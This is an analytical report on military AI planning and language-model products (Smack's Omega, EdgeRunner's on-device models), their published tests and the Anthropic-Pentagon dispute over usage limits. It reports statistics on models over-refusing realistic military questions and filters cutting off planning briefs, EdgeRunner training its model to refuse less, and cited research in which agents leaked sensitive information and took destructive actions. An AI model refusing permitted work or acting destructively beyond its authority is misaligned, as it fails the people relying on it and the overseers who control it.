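The first plan meets every deadline, but then Aircraft 3 breaks down before take-off. The repair that works gives its fuel delivery to Aircraft 1 and moves the food, which the breakdown had not affected, to Aircraft 2. A simpler change would give the fuel to Aircraft 2, which has no second trip, and leave everything else alone. But Aircraft 2 gets back at 10:00, leaves again at 11:00 and would deliver the fuel at 14:00, two hours late. Of the 120 ways to divide and order four deliveries between two aircraft, only the working repair and the same plan with the aircraft swapped meet every deadline. The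 repair leaves no spare time for the fuel or the food, so a commander might want to know which matters more.

A computer can check 120 plans instantly, but with 20 deliveries and ten aircraft there are more than 10 trillion trillion possible plans. Planning programs therefore need shortcuts that rule out most of them, and hard problems can still take too long to solve.

In reinforcement learning, a program works through a problem many times in a simulator, receives a score each time and gradually learns to favour the choices that scored well. In the aircraft example, it might get one point for each delivery that arrives on time, over thousands of simulated mornings with random breakdowns. The obvious fix would earn three points and the better one four, so the program would learn to move the food. Training is slow, but a trained model can answer almost at once, which suits quick repairs to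 a plan. Its answer is not guaranteed to meet every deadline, but a conventional algorithm can check that afterwards. Smack has not explained how Omega divides the work between the two methods.

Markoff considers the simulator Smack's main advantage. Smack's staff interview people with military experience, encode the physics of a scenario and run it. The experts then go through it frame by frame and point out what would never happen. Once the scenario is good, Smack generates thousands of variations on it. Smack also encodes some of the experts' knowledge as constraints on what can happen in the simulation.

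Markoff said the hardest technical problem was balancing physics against human judgment. Simulating every sensor and aircraft in full detail would take too much computing, so Smack relies on experienced officers to fill the gaps. If the officers misjudge how China would respond to an attack, the model will learn plans that depend on their mistake and may work only in simulation. Markoff told Defense One that "there is no training set for World War Three." There is little data that could expose such a mistake in advance.

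### What a language model can and cannot do

Markoff also told Defense One that models like Claude cannot choose between competing goals or do the time and distance calculations that determine where each munition has to be and when. In a large operation, aircraft and sensors converge from around the world, and some tasks have to happen a set number of seconds before others.

Published tests support him only in part. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), every model tested fell to 20% accuracy or worse when it had to plan by itself how to rearrange 30 blocks. But *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, solved all 48 hard problems in a similar block puzzle and all 48 in another puzzle, Grippers. Two classical planners, which were designed for this kind of puzzle and had five minutes per problem, solved between 15% and 65%.

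These puzzles are still much simpler than a strike plan, in which many jobs compete for the same machines and many penalties force trade-offs. *SCHEDBench* (2026) points out that earlier tests of language models did not isolate the features that make scheduling hard, including these two.

A language model can also work with a conventional planner. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* describes a method in which the model translates a problem into a formal language and the planner solves it. A large AI company could build this around its own model, so Smack's lasting advantage, if it has one, is more likely to be its simulator and military expertise. Smack was also less dismissive of Claude elsewhere. WIRED's *AI JOE* reports that Smack said its models would soon surpass Claude at planning and executing military operations, which suggests that they had not yet done so in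 March.

An older experiment gives some support to Markoff's point about competing goals. In *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a language model wrote plans for a simulated battle. The best version scored only 3.4% below a human expert on average, but the model's plans led to more friendly casualties than those of other methods. A commander might reject such a plan despite its good score, though language models have improved a great deal since then.

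Omega uses another company's language model, though Markoff said its role was limited and that it drew its answers from Smack's own "context graph", presumably a structured store of facts about the operation. He did not say which model it was or what it did, but an obvious use would be reading the documents that a commander uploads.

Omega's own models are small enough to run on local machines, so it does not need a constant connection. Each site works within limits set by a higher headquarters, solves its own part of the problem when communications fail and sends data when it can. If those limits are poorly set, two isolated sites could both count on the same refuelling aircraft and not find out until they reconnect.

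Markoff also described a defence against an enemy who floods the sensors with false data. Smack checks new data before any model learns from it, and can retrain one small model without changing the others. This protects future versions of Omega better than it protects the plans the current version makes. Even models that have never learned from false data can mistake a decoy for a missile launcher, and a classical planner will then produce a logical plan to destroy it.

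### The claim of 15 minutes

In the April Reuters story, Stone wrote that Smack's prototype cuts a months-long planning process to roughly 15 minutes. He did not attribute the claim to anyone, explain who had timed the software or what the 15 minutes included, or mention any measure of the plans' quality. The figure probably came from Smack, and neither the company nor the Marine Corps is known to have published a test supporting it.

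Other accounts give very different figures for how long the work takes without Omega.

| Source | Work | Time without Omega | Speed-up if Omega takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, April | Operational planning | Months | 5,760 times, if two months |
| Military Times, September | Strikes over the next month or two | Sometimes about a month | 2,880 times |
| Cerebral Valley, early 2026 | One wave of coordinated strikes | Three to four days | 288 to 384 times |
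| The Next Web, August | Generating targeting options and repairing plans | Hours | 16 times, if four hours |

All of these could be true, since they describe different jobs. But a staff that takes two months to produce a plan spends part of that time waiting for intelligence, briefing its superiors and negotiating with other headquarters over who gets which aircraft. If drafting and calculation take 20 of the 60 days, reducing them to 15 minutes still leaves the other 40 days.

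In March, Smack Technologies promised campaign planning "in seconds", but by August it was promising plans in minutes and updates in seconds.

Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit project that gives planning staffs AI agents, may be a better guide to what a whole staff gains. An unnamed research organisation found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because it appears in marketing for the software company Scale AI. The advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, also applies it to strategic and operational planning in general, although mission analysis is only one step in that planning.

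### Trials of other planning software

Software has been able to produce detailed battle plans in minutes since the early 2000s, when Kott and colleagues built CADET. It turned a commander's outline into a plan of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop, and the user then spent 5 to 30 minutes correcting the result. A staff of three or four people typically needed two to eight hours for the same work.

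CADET's developers also tested the quality of its plans. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes a trial with five scenarios from US Army exercises and nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels. The developers put CADET's plans and the human ones in the same format and assigned them to the judges at random. The judges gave both about the same grades, although CADET's plans took about 20 minutes and the human ones about 16 person-hours. However, the judges saw the plans only on paper, and a human had supplied the outline that CADET filled in.

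The US Air Force has run the best-known recent trials, a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to build or adapt tools. The Air Force then tests the tools against people working without them.

| Trial | Task | With AI | People alone | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | Three times as many valid solutions, about seven times faster | Baseline | About the same |
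| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About the same overall, but one algorithm was only 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Complete courses of action | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

The DASH 1 results come from one Breaking Defense article, except for the speed, which comes from another, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The second article also quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that not all of the AI's plans in DASH 2 would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor when clouds would block its view, an example Claude gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

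Henley's Air Force account of the same trial, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, sounded more positive. It reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one adjustment would have raised the weak algorithm from 70% to more than 90%. Claude and Henley can both be right, because people make mistakes too. But an expert needs time to find subtle mistakes. If three plans in ten are wrong and an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, ten plans that took eight seconds to write take another 20 minutes to approve.

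DASH 3 produced the most impressive result. Six company teams and one Air Force team supplied the tools, and the human operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the Air Force officer in charge. Henley gives a validity score only for the best tool and does not explain how the Air Force judged whether a plan was viable.

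Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately stressed the operators and given them problems outside their usual training, so 48% probably understates what an experienced staff would achieve. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written briefing beforehand. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that troops can carry out, and Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) still thought the trial showed that machines can produce usable options very quickly once someone has prepared the problem.

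The Air Force ran another DASH in May 2026, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or errors.

No published test of Omega has been found. The Air Force did not name the companies in DASH 3, so it is unclear whether Smack was among them. The results on speed probably apply to Omega, since very different programs have all produced plans in seconds or minutes. The 97% figure does not, because it comes from one unnamed tool working on short tactical problems, while Smack's Marine Corps prototype plans one to three months ahead. Over that time the enemy will react, and it becomes much harder to judge whether a plan is viable.

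Omega probably needs its data prepared too, because it also starts from documents and intelligence that someone has to supply. If Smack's engineers have to clean them up first, the 15 minutes don't include that work.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) notes that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature any of these military systems are. But the Marine Corps could still repeat the CADET trial with Omega. Officers with the right clearance could grade plans from Omega and from a human staff without knowing which were which, and the Marines could publish the grades without revealing the plans.

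## EdgeRunner's on-device models and their published tests

Smack has published no test of Omega, but EdgeRunner has published two papers on its language models. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that fits on a laptop with GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, and reported that the two did about equally well on military questions. The second paper, from 2026, measured how often language models refuse to answer such questions. Every listed author works for EdgeRunner, and Saltsman is an author of both papers.

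### How EdgeRunner made its model

EdgeRunner made its model by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on 1.6 million questions and answers about military documents and websites. Other language models produced the questions and answers. One summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers about it section by section, and a third corrected small faults and threw out the bad ones.

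EdgeRunner did more than 40 full training runs to find the right settings. The final model went through the data ten times, changing very little at each step, because bigger changes damaged gpt-oss-20b's existing abilities. In one pair of runs, steps ten times larger led to about four and a half times as many errors on infantry questions. Adding worked-out reasoning to the training data also made the results worse. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest this happened because they were trying to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning. EdgeRunner therefore mostly added military knowledge to a model whose reasoning ability came from OpenAI.

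Fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks, so EdgeRunner compared its version with the original on six general tests, each at three settings. The only statistically significant drop was in school mathematics at the lowest setting.

### What fits on a laptop

A computer has to hold a model's parameters in memory to run it. At two bytes each, the 20 billion parameters of gpt-oss-20b would take up 40 gigabytes, which is more memory than most laptops have. OpenAI stores most of them in about half a byte each, so the model fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. EdgeRunner trained its version at the larger size and then compressed it the same way. The model is fast for its size because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word it generates.

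Speed depends on the machine. EdgeRunner measured the speed of gpt-oss-20b on three machines in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It assumed that a typical question involves reading 10,890 tokens, mostly earlier conversation and document extracts, and writing 2,625, including the model's reasoning. The last column below combines the measured speeds with these token counts.

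| Hardware | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second | Time for a typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with an Nvidia RTX 5090 | 10,944 | 262 | 11 seconds |
| MacBook Pro (M4 Max) | 1,659 | 95 | 34 seconds |
| MacBook Air (M3) | 365 | 23 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| GPT-5 over the internet | Not given | 155 | 17 seconds for the writing alone |

The wait can be shorter in practice because software can avoid rereading the parts of a conversation it has already processed. Even two minutes may be acceptable to a medic looking up a procedure offline. The wait matters more for agents, which call the model many times to finish one job. EdgeRunner estimates that an agent reads about 628,000 tokens and writes 22,000 for each task. At the speeds above, that takes about ten minutes on the MacBook Pro and 45 on the MacBook Air.

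The company also argues that local models save money. It estimated that GPT-5 would cost $249 a year for someone who asks 25 questions every working day, and $6,273 for someone who assigns 25 agent tasks a day. A local model has no charge per use once the military has bought the hardware. But 25 agent tasks would take the MacBook Air more than 18 hours, so only units with better machines could get the larger saving. The saving on plain questions is small, and units that can reach GenAI.mil already get frontier models without paying for them.

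The stronger argument for local models is that they work without a connection. An enemy may cut connections, and security rules restrict them for classified data even in peacetime. EdgeRunner is working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships, according to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026). A submerged submarine cannot count on reaching ChatGPT, so a small model there is best compared with having no model.

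A small model has less room to store facts and usually does worse on difficult problems outside its speciality. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) reports six general tests on which GPT-5 averaged 82.4 out of 100, an open model with 30 billion parameters averaged 69.1, and one with 8 billion averaged 63.5. EdgeRunner partly compensates by letting the user select a document, which the software searches for relevant passages before the model answers. This helps when the answer is in the document, but less when the user needs a judgment that no manual contains.

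### The comparison with GPT-5

EdgeRunner tested the two models on four sets of questions. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions without help from AI. AI helped produce the other three sets, and three Army officers with more than 45 years of combined experience checked them. The published examples cover doctrine and good practice, including the steps a combat medic should take to prevent disease under an Army manual on field sanitation.

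Both models have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason before answering, and EdgeRunner compared them at all three. A third model graded every answer against a reference answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The table shows which model did significantly better.

| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner |
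| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner | EdgeRunner |

EdgeRunner won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The company's press release, *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT 5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks*, presented this as equality. The paper says the model "matches or exceeds GPT-5 task performance with 95%+ statistical significance", apart from the two losses. This misreads the ties, which mean only that the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On a small test, chance can produce quite large differences.

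On the medic test at the medium setting, EdgeRunner's model made 32% more errors than GPT-5. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. EdgeRunner's cutoff was 5%, so it called the result a tie. The paper's figures imply that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4% fewer errors than GPT-5 to 68% more. Most of that range favours GPT-5, and GPT-5 won outright at the high setting.

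The cyber test is even less informative. EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, and the paper again recorded a tie. By the same calculation, the model's true error rate could be less than half of GPT-5's or more than double it. EdgeRunner withheld the scores, but the published margins of error suggest that GPT-5 got only a handful of the 142 questions wrong, so the gap may be only two or three answers.

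EdgeRunner can also have an advantage in a result counted as a tie. On combat arms at the medium setting, its model made 27% fewer errors than GPT-5, and that result was still a tie. To show that two models are equal, testers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then ask enough questions to rule out anything larger. Only the 5,000-question test comes close to meeting that standard. On that test, EdgeRunner's model made about 5% more errors at the low setting and 5% fewer at the other two, so the two models were nearly equal on that kind of question.

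Scores on the small tests can change a lot between similar training runs. EdgeRunner trained another model from the same starting model and data as EdgeRunner 20B, with slightly different settings. It made 25% fewer errors than EdgeRunner 20B on the medic test at medium reasoning, which would have put it level with GPT-5, but 37% more on the cyber test. A company that trains dozens of versions and sees their scores on the same tests can also choose one that scored well partly by luck.

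The way EdgeRunner wrote the questions probably also helped its model. EdgeRunner used the same process, with different instructions, to produce the training data and three of the four tests. It removed identical and very similar questions, but its model was still trained on the same style of question and answer, and probably on some of the same manuals. GPT-5 had to answer from memory, though a soldier using it for real work could attach the manual.

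Outsiders cannot check any of this because EdgeRunner keeps the questions private, citing national security. The company invites American service members and civil servants to ask for an audit, but no audit has become public.

### Other tests and newer models

The closest thing to an outside check comes from South Korea, where Park and colleagues built their own military model and test. They started from an open model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on American doctrine, government documents and a decade of defence news. Training raised its score on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 86%, which beat a general model nearly four times its size but fell short of GPT-5's 92%. On open-ended questions, it scored 64.5 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 72.3.

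This supports EdgeRunner's method more than its claim to match GPT-5. Fine-tuning on military material clearly helps a small model, but here it was not enough to equal GPT-5. EdgeRunner 20B, which Park and colleagues mention but did not test, has more than twice as many parameters as the small model and might have done better. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to decide which questions to keep.

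GPT-5 is also no longer a good measure of the frontier. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and its competitors have released newer models too. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what the problem is. Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and had to write a brief, which a judge model checked against a list of expert requirements. On a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4, itself newer than the model EdgeRunner claimed to match.

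The best model in that test, Muse Spark 1.3, met only 62% of the requirements. On average, the models did best on points that one document stated outright, meeting 58% of those requirements, and worst on judgments they had to infer, meeting 33%. Most failures were omissions, so a model can know a lot of doctrine and still leave out much of what a planning staff needs. EdgeRunner's tests use short questions and reference answers, which mostly measure what models already do best. MA-Bench comes mostly from employees of Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military, and it includes no briefs by human planners for comparison.

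Human examiners have tested some large models more directly. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* (2026), Kevin Boyce, John Nagl and Kristan Wheaton describe giving ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's oral examination. All four passed, and the faculty panels gave Claude an average of 3.98, an A, and the other three about a B+, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The long conversations also revealed weaknesses that single questions miss, such as giving in to pressure from the examiner and performing worse as the conversation went on. EdgeRunner has not published a test of this kind.

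### Which questions the models refused

The second paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), uses 221 questions written by Army veterans. The main contributor had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans had to write realistic questions that soldiers often ask but that an AI model might treat as unsafe. EdgeRunner tested 31 public models and three of its own military models on these questions.

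The company's software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another model checked whether the response was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. The paper's tests did not measure whether the answers were right, so a high answer rate does not show that the answers were useful.

EdgeRunner also used AI to make two larger sets of questions. The first has 1,047 new questions, many of them unrealistic or impossible to answer. The second has 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions.

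| Model | Answered, veterans' questions | Answered, new AI-written questions | Answered, variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 67.1% | 86.7% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 67.5% | 85.9% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 6.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 15.9% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 4.3% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 4.3% | 20.7% |

EdgeRunner 20B, which the company had promoted as equal to GPT-5 for soldiers, answered only about seven of the veterans' 221 questions. The original model, gpt-oss-20b, answered at the same rate, so training on 1.6 million military questions and answers had not changed the caution that OpenAI trained into it. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that its competitors' models refuse too much, but this result also counted against its own product. The company then altered the model to refuse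 less often, which somewhat reduced its performance on other tasks.

The figures are also awkward for the Pentagon's account of its dispute with Anthropic. Michael had worried that a refusal might leave troops exposed during an operation. Yet the public version of Claude answered about nine times as many of the veterans' questions as GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's models were among those that replaced Claude. EdgeRunner did not test the versions that suppliers adapt for government, which may answer questions that the public versions refuse, so the figures do not show that the Pentagon ended up with a more reluctant model. The test left out Claude Gov and came too early to include ChatGPT Mil, the GenAI.mil version that Oliverio (2026) described in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*.

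The rates don't describe ordinary use either, because the veterans chose questions that were likely to provoke refusals. If one in every 100 questions a soldier asked were of this kind, a model that refused 97% of such questions and answered everything else would refuse about one question in 100. Small changes to the questions also affect the rates considerably. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39% of the veterans' questions but 54% of the variations on them.

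Defense One overlooked this distinction when it reported that agents built on the best-known models reject military commanders' orders about 98% of the time. That figure seems to be the refusal rate of one model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, on the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 26% of the same questions. Also, EdgeRunner tested how models respond to questions, not how agents respond to orders.

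MA-Bench gives a better idea of how often refusals interrupt planning work, because its experts did not choose the scenarios to provoke refusals. Content filters cut off only one of the 20 models, Claude Fable 5.1. They ended nine of its briefs partway through, including every brief on one of the ten crises and four of the five on another. A staff using Claude Fable 5.1 in either of those crises would probably have had to finish the analysis without it.

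### The Army's model

EdgeRunner-Camo, the model that the company and the Army announced in August 2026, has a better source of training data than manuals alone, because conversations with CamoGPT, the Army's own chatbot, show what soldiers really ask. CamoGPT dates from 2024, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports that thousands of people use it every day. EdgeRunner and the Army's AI centre analysed 1.4 million of these conversations, containing 17.7 million messages, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Defense Post report. They removed personal information, questions with no military content, and questions that a model could not answer without other tools or a search. The summary wrongly describes CamoGPT as an older EdgeRunner model, so its other details should be treated with some caution.

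The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* quotes Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the small team behind CamoGPT, as saying that a model made for the Army would be much better at recognising its acronyms and basing recommendations on its doctrine. The team was already putting more effort into developing one.

The partners said that the new model cut errors by up to 37% on six new tests of Army tasks, so the improvement on the other five could have been much smaller. The announcement, as Intelligence Community News published it, does not identify the model used for comparison, which might have been CamoGPT, an earlier EdgeRunner model, or the untuned model that EdgeRunner started from. A 37% cut could lower the share of wrong answers from 40% to about 25%, or from 10% to about 6%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a soldier who has to rely on the answers.

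The announcement refers readers to a separate report for the results and methods, but there is no known public copy. No independent test of EdgeRunner-Camo or any other EdgeRunner model is known either. The Army helped create the six tests, which makes them more credible than tests a company writes alone, but the Army is also a partner in the project and wants it to succeed.

The partners call EdgeRunner-Camo open-weight, but the public probably cannot download it. EdgeRunner trained the model in a secure environment approved for IL5 whenever the data included controlled unclassified information, and the Army is unlikely to release a model that might repeat that information.

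### Models that other companies built

EdgeRunner's best-documented model began as an OpenAI model, although the company presents itself as an alternative to the big AI companies. Saltsman told Defense One that working with those companies' models had led him to develop models in a completely different way. EdgeRunner Medium began as Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight, 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. An earlier model, called EdgeRunner-Tactical-24B in EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Announces Public Beta for Military Users* (2025), is the same size and may also have come from Mistral.

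Building on open models makes sense for a small company because it gets years of other people's research for free. OpenAI cannot take back a copy of gpt-oss-20b that is already running on a Navy server, and EdgeRunner can switch to a better model when one appears. The choice of model can matter a lot. Of EdgeRunner's two main models, the one from Mistral answered about 64% of the veterans' questions and the one from OpenAI answered 3%.

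But EdgeRunner depends on the big companies for its next model. If they stop releasing good small models, or release them only under terms that exclude military work, EdgeRunner will have to use older ones or train its own. Buying from EdgeRunner therefore gives the Pentagon another company that adapts and installs models, but does little to reduce the Pentagon's dependence on the few companies that can build them.

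EdgeRunner based its agent, WarClaw, on OpenClaw, a framework that lets a language model operate other software (James, 2026, *EdgeRunner Launches WarClaw Agentic AI & Decision Support*). Defense One introduced WarClaw as a safer kind of agent, citing research in which agents leaked sensitive information and carried out destructive actions. Those agents used Claude or the Chinese model Kimi, but they also ran in OpenClaw. EdgeRunner calls WarClaw a hardened version of OpenClaw and says it needs the operator's permission before choosing a strategy. The company has not published a test showing that its changes prevent the failures in that research.

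EdgeRunner would like to do more of the training itself. In the first paper, it said it was experimenting with training models from scratch on its own collection of military documents, and in the second it argued that a military model should be designed from the ground up. Training from scratch is much more expensive than fine-tuning, and EdgeRunner has raised only a tiny fraction of what Reflection had raised before releasing its first frontier open-weight model.

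## Who limits military use when the supplier changes

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work for insisting on two limits, while EdgeRunner altered a model to refuse fewer military questions. Changing suppliers can therefore change who is able to restrict the military's use of AI. Amodei, Michael and Markoff have each said who they think should have that power.

### Three answers

Anthropic holds that a supplier may decline to sell its product for uses it thinks unsafe. In his public refusal of 26 February, *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person, may one day prove critical to defence. But he wrote that current frontier models are too unreliable for them, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply something that endangered troops and civilians. He also warned that AI surveillance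 can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life. A developer knows its model's weaknesses well and may see such dangers before Congress does.

Michael objected that no supplier can foresee what an army will need. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he spent three months going through scenarios with Anthropic, such as a night attack on a sleeping base by hundreds of drones, or a hypersonic missile barrage that leaves 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic agreed to exceptions but wanted a call whenever the department needed another. Anthropic has called this "patently false". Michael said he could not list every exception for a department of three million people.

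In early March Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military, and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. That answers the charge that it wanted to approve individual missions. But restricting a broad area of use can still determine an operational decision. For example, if a missile defence system counts as a fully autonomous weapon, the commander with 90 seconds to respond cannot use Claude in it.

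Michael thinks the government should set the limits, within the law. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and the department already has its own restrictions and safety tests. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military can't be sure what it can rely on if a supplier controls lawful uses. The same principle would apply under any president. An essay in Lawfare asks whether a future president should be able to drop xAI if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

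The trouble with "all lawful uses" is that the government decides what is lawful. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government is often the only interpreter at the moment of use, and that a supplier's legal remedy may arrive months or years later. The law also has gaps, especially for personal data that anyone can buy. Michael asked why Anthropic could scrape the internet while the department could not buy databases. One answer is that Anthropic has no power to arrest people. Michael also said that the department is not the FBI and that domestic surveillance is not its business, but a later official could disagree.

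Daniel Castro argues in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) that Congress should settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leaving them to executive pressure or private contracts. Michael's own appeal to elected government also supports this, since Congress is elected too and has passed no law that fully answers either question.

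Markoff puts the responsibility on the troops. He told WIRED that the people who deploy the technology and make sure its use is ethical "need to be in a uniform". They have sworn to follow the rules of war, they know the situation, and a court martial can punish them. But an officer can only answer for what he can judge. If Omega produces a strike plan with hundreds of timed tasks in 15 minutes, he cannot check every task, and the Air Force found in its trials that mistakes in such plans can be subtle.

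Markoff could reply that officers already fire missiles they could not have built, because they trust the people who tested them. That argument holds if the military tests planning software as thoroughly as missiles, so his position depends on the military's own rules. The argument is weaker for surveillance, where an analyst who obeys a lawful order has little say in whether the programme exists. His position also suits Smack, which has no restrictions to negotiate with its main customer.

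### Where a limit can sit

| Place | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier and the Pentagon | A remedy usually comes after the breach |
| The model's refusals | Whoever last trained the model | The model sees only the request, and further training can remove the refusal |
| Delivery | Whoever runs the servers | It needs a connection and some view of what users are doing |
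| Military rules | The Pentagon, and Congress if it legislates | The Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own rules |

The strength of a contractual limit like Anthropic's depends on the type of contract, as Tillipman also explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The government generally buys ordinary commercial software on commercial terms. Under an Other Transaction agreement like Anthropic's, the supplier has only the rights it negotiated. When a model is inside another company's product, as Claude is in Maven, a private agreement between the two companies also applies.

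A model's refusal can stop a use before it happens. But a medic treating nerve gas casualties and someone planning a poisoning may ask similar questions, and the model cannot identify the user. In his January strategy, Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman interprets this as covering refusals as well as contracts.

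### OpenAI's cloud and EdgeRunner's laptops

OpenAI limits military use mainly by controlling how the Pentagon accesses its models. Its February agreement lets the Pentagon use them for "all lawful purposes", but only through the cloud, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Every request therefore goes to servers where OpenAI runs its "safety stack", a set of filters and monitoring tools around the model. The company says it can update these tools and verify for itself that nobody is crossing its limits, with help from security-cleared engineers.

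Cloud delivery also makes it harder to build the model into a weapon. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, wrote that autonomous systems need a model that runs on board, Defense One reported. A drone that loses its connection over a battlefield cannot get answers from a data centre. But a person or another program could still pass a list of targets from ChatGPT to a drone, so cloud delivery limits how a weapon flies and fires more than how the military picks its targets.

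The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy "requires human control", so it adds less to the government's existing rules than it first appears to. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so any later loosening by the Pentagon would not apply to its models. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract.

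On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data. The ban covers much of what worried Amodei, but Tillipman is concerned about the word "intentionally". An analyst could ask for a summary of foreign messages and also receive details about Americans, and the two sides might disagree about whether that was intentional surveillance.

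This arrangement seems to give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. Yet the Pentagon, which banned Anthropic partly out of fear that the company might cut it off, accepted the arrangement within hours of the ban. Tillipman argues that the Pentagon did so because OpenAI let the government interpret the limits. Altman told his staff that they do not get to make operational decisions. The published extracts do not settle what happens if OpenAI's filters block a lawful request.

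Once EdgeRunner's software is running on a ship's server, the company never receives the prompts and cannot filter them, notice misuse or switch the model off. For the installed copy, this removes the risk that worried Michael, that a supplier would pull out in the middle of an operation. Running the software on the ship also keeps it available if a data centre is attacked. Defense One notes that Iran targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain.

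But nobody outside the military can then see what the model is doing. OpenAI said it kept its models off such devices because the models might be used in autonomous lethal weapons. EdgeRunner's models mostly answer questions and draft documents, so they are fairly unlikely to be misused in a weapon for now. It would be much easier to use them to sort through files on Americans. The military could log every prompt and have inspectors read the logs, but it would be checking itself.

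### The appeals court's reasoning

EdgeRunner would still have some influence over later versions of its models, and such influence was central to the D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic. The 2018 law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors.

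CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority disagreed. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow something, neither of which requires a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

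Anthropic also said it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". This reasonably describes how AI companies work. A customer soon falls behind if it doesn't update its model, and it has to trust the developer again with each update.

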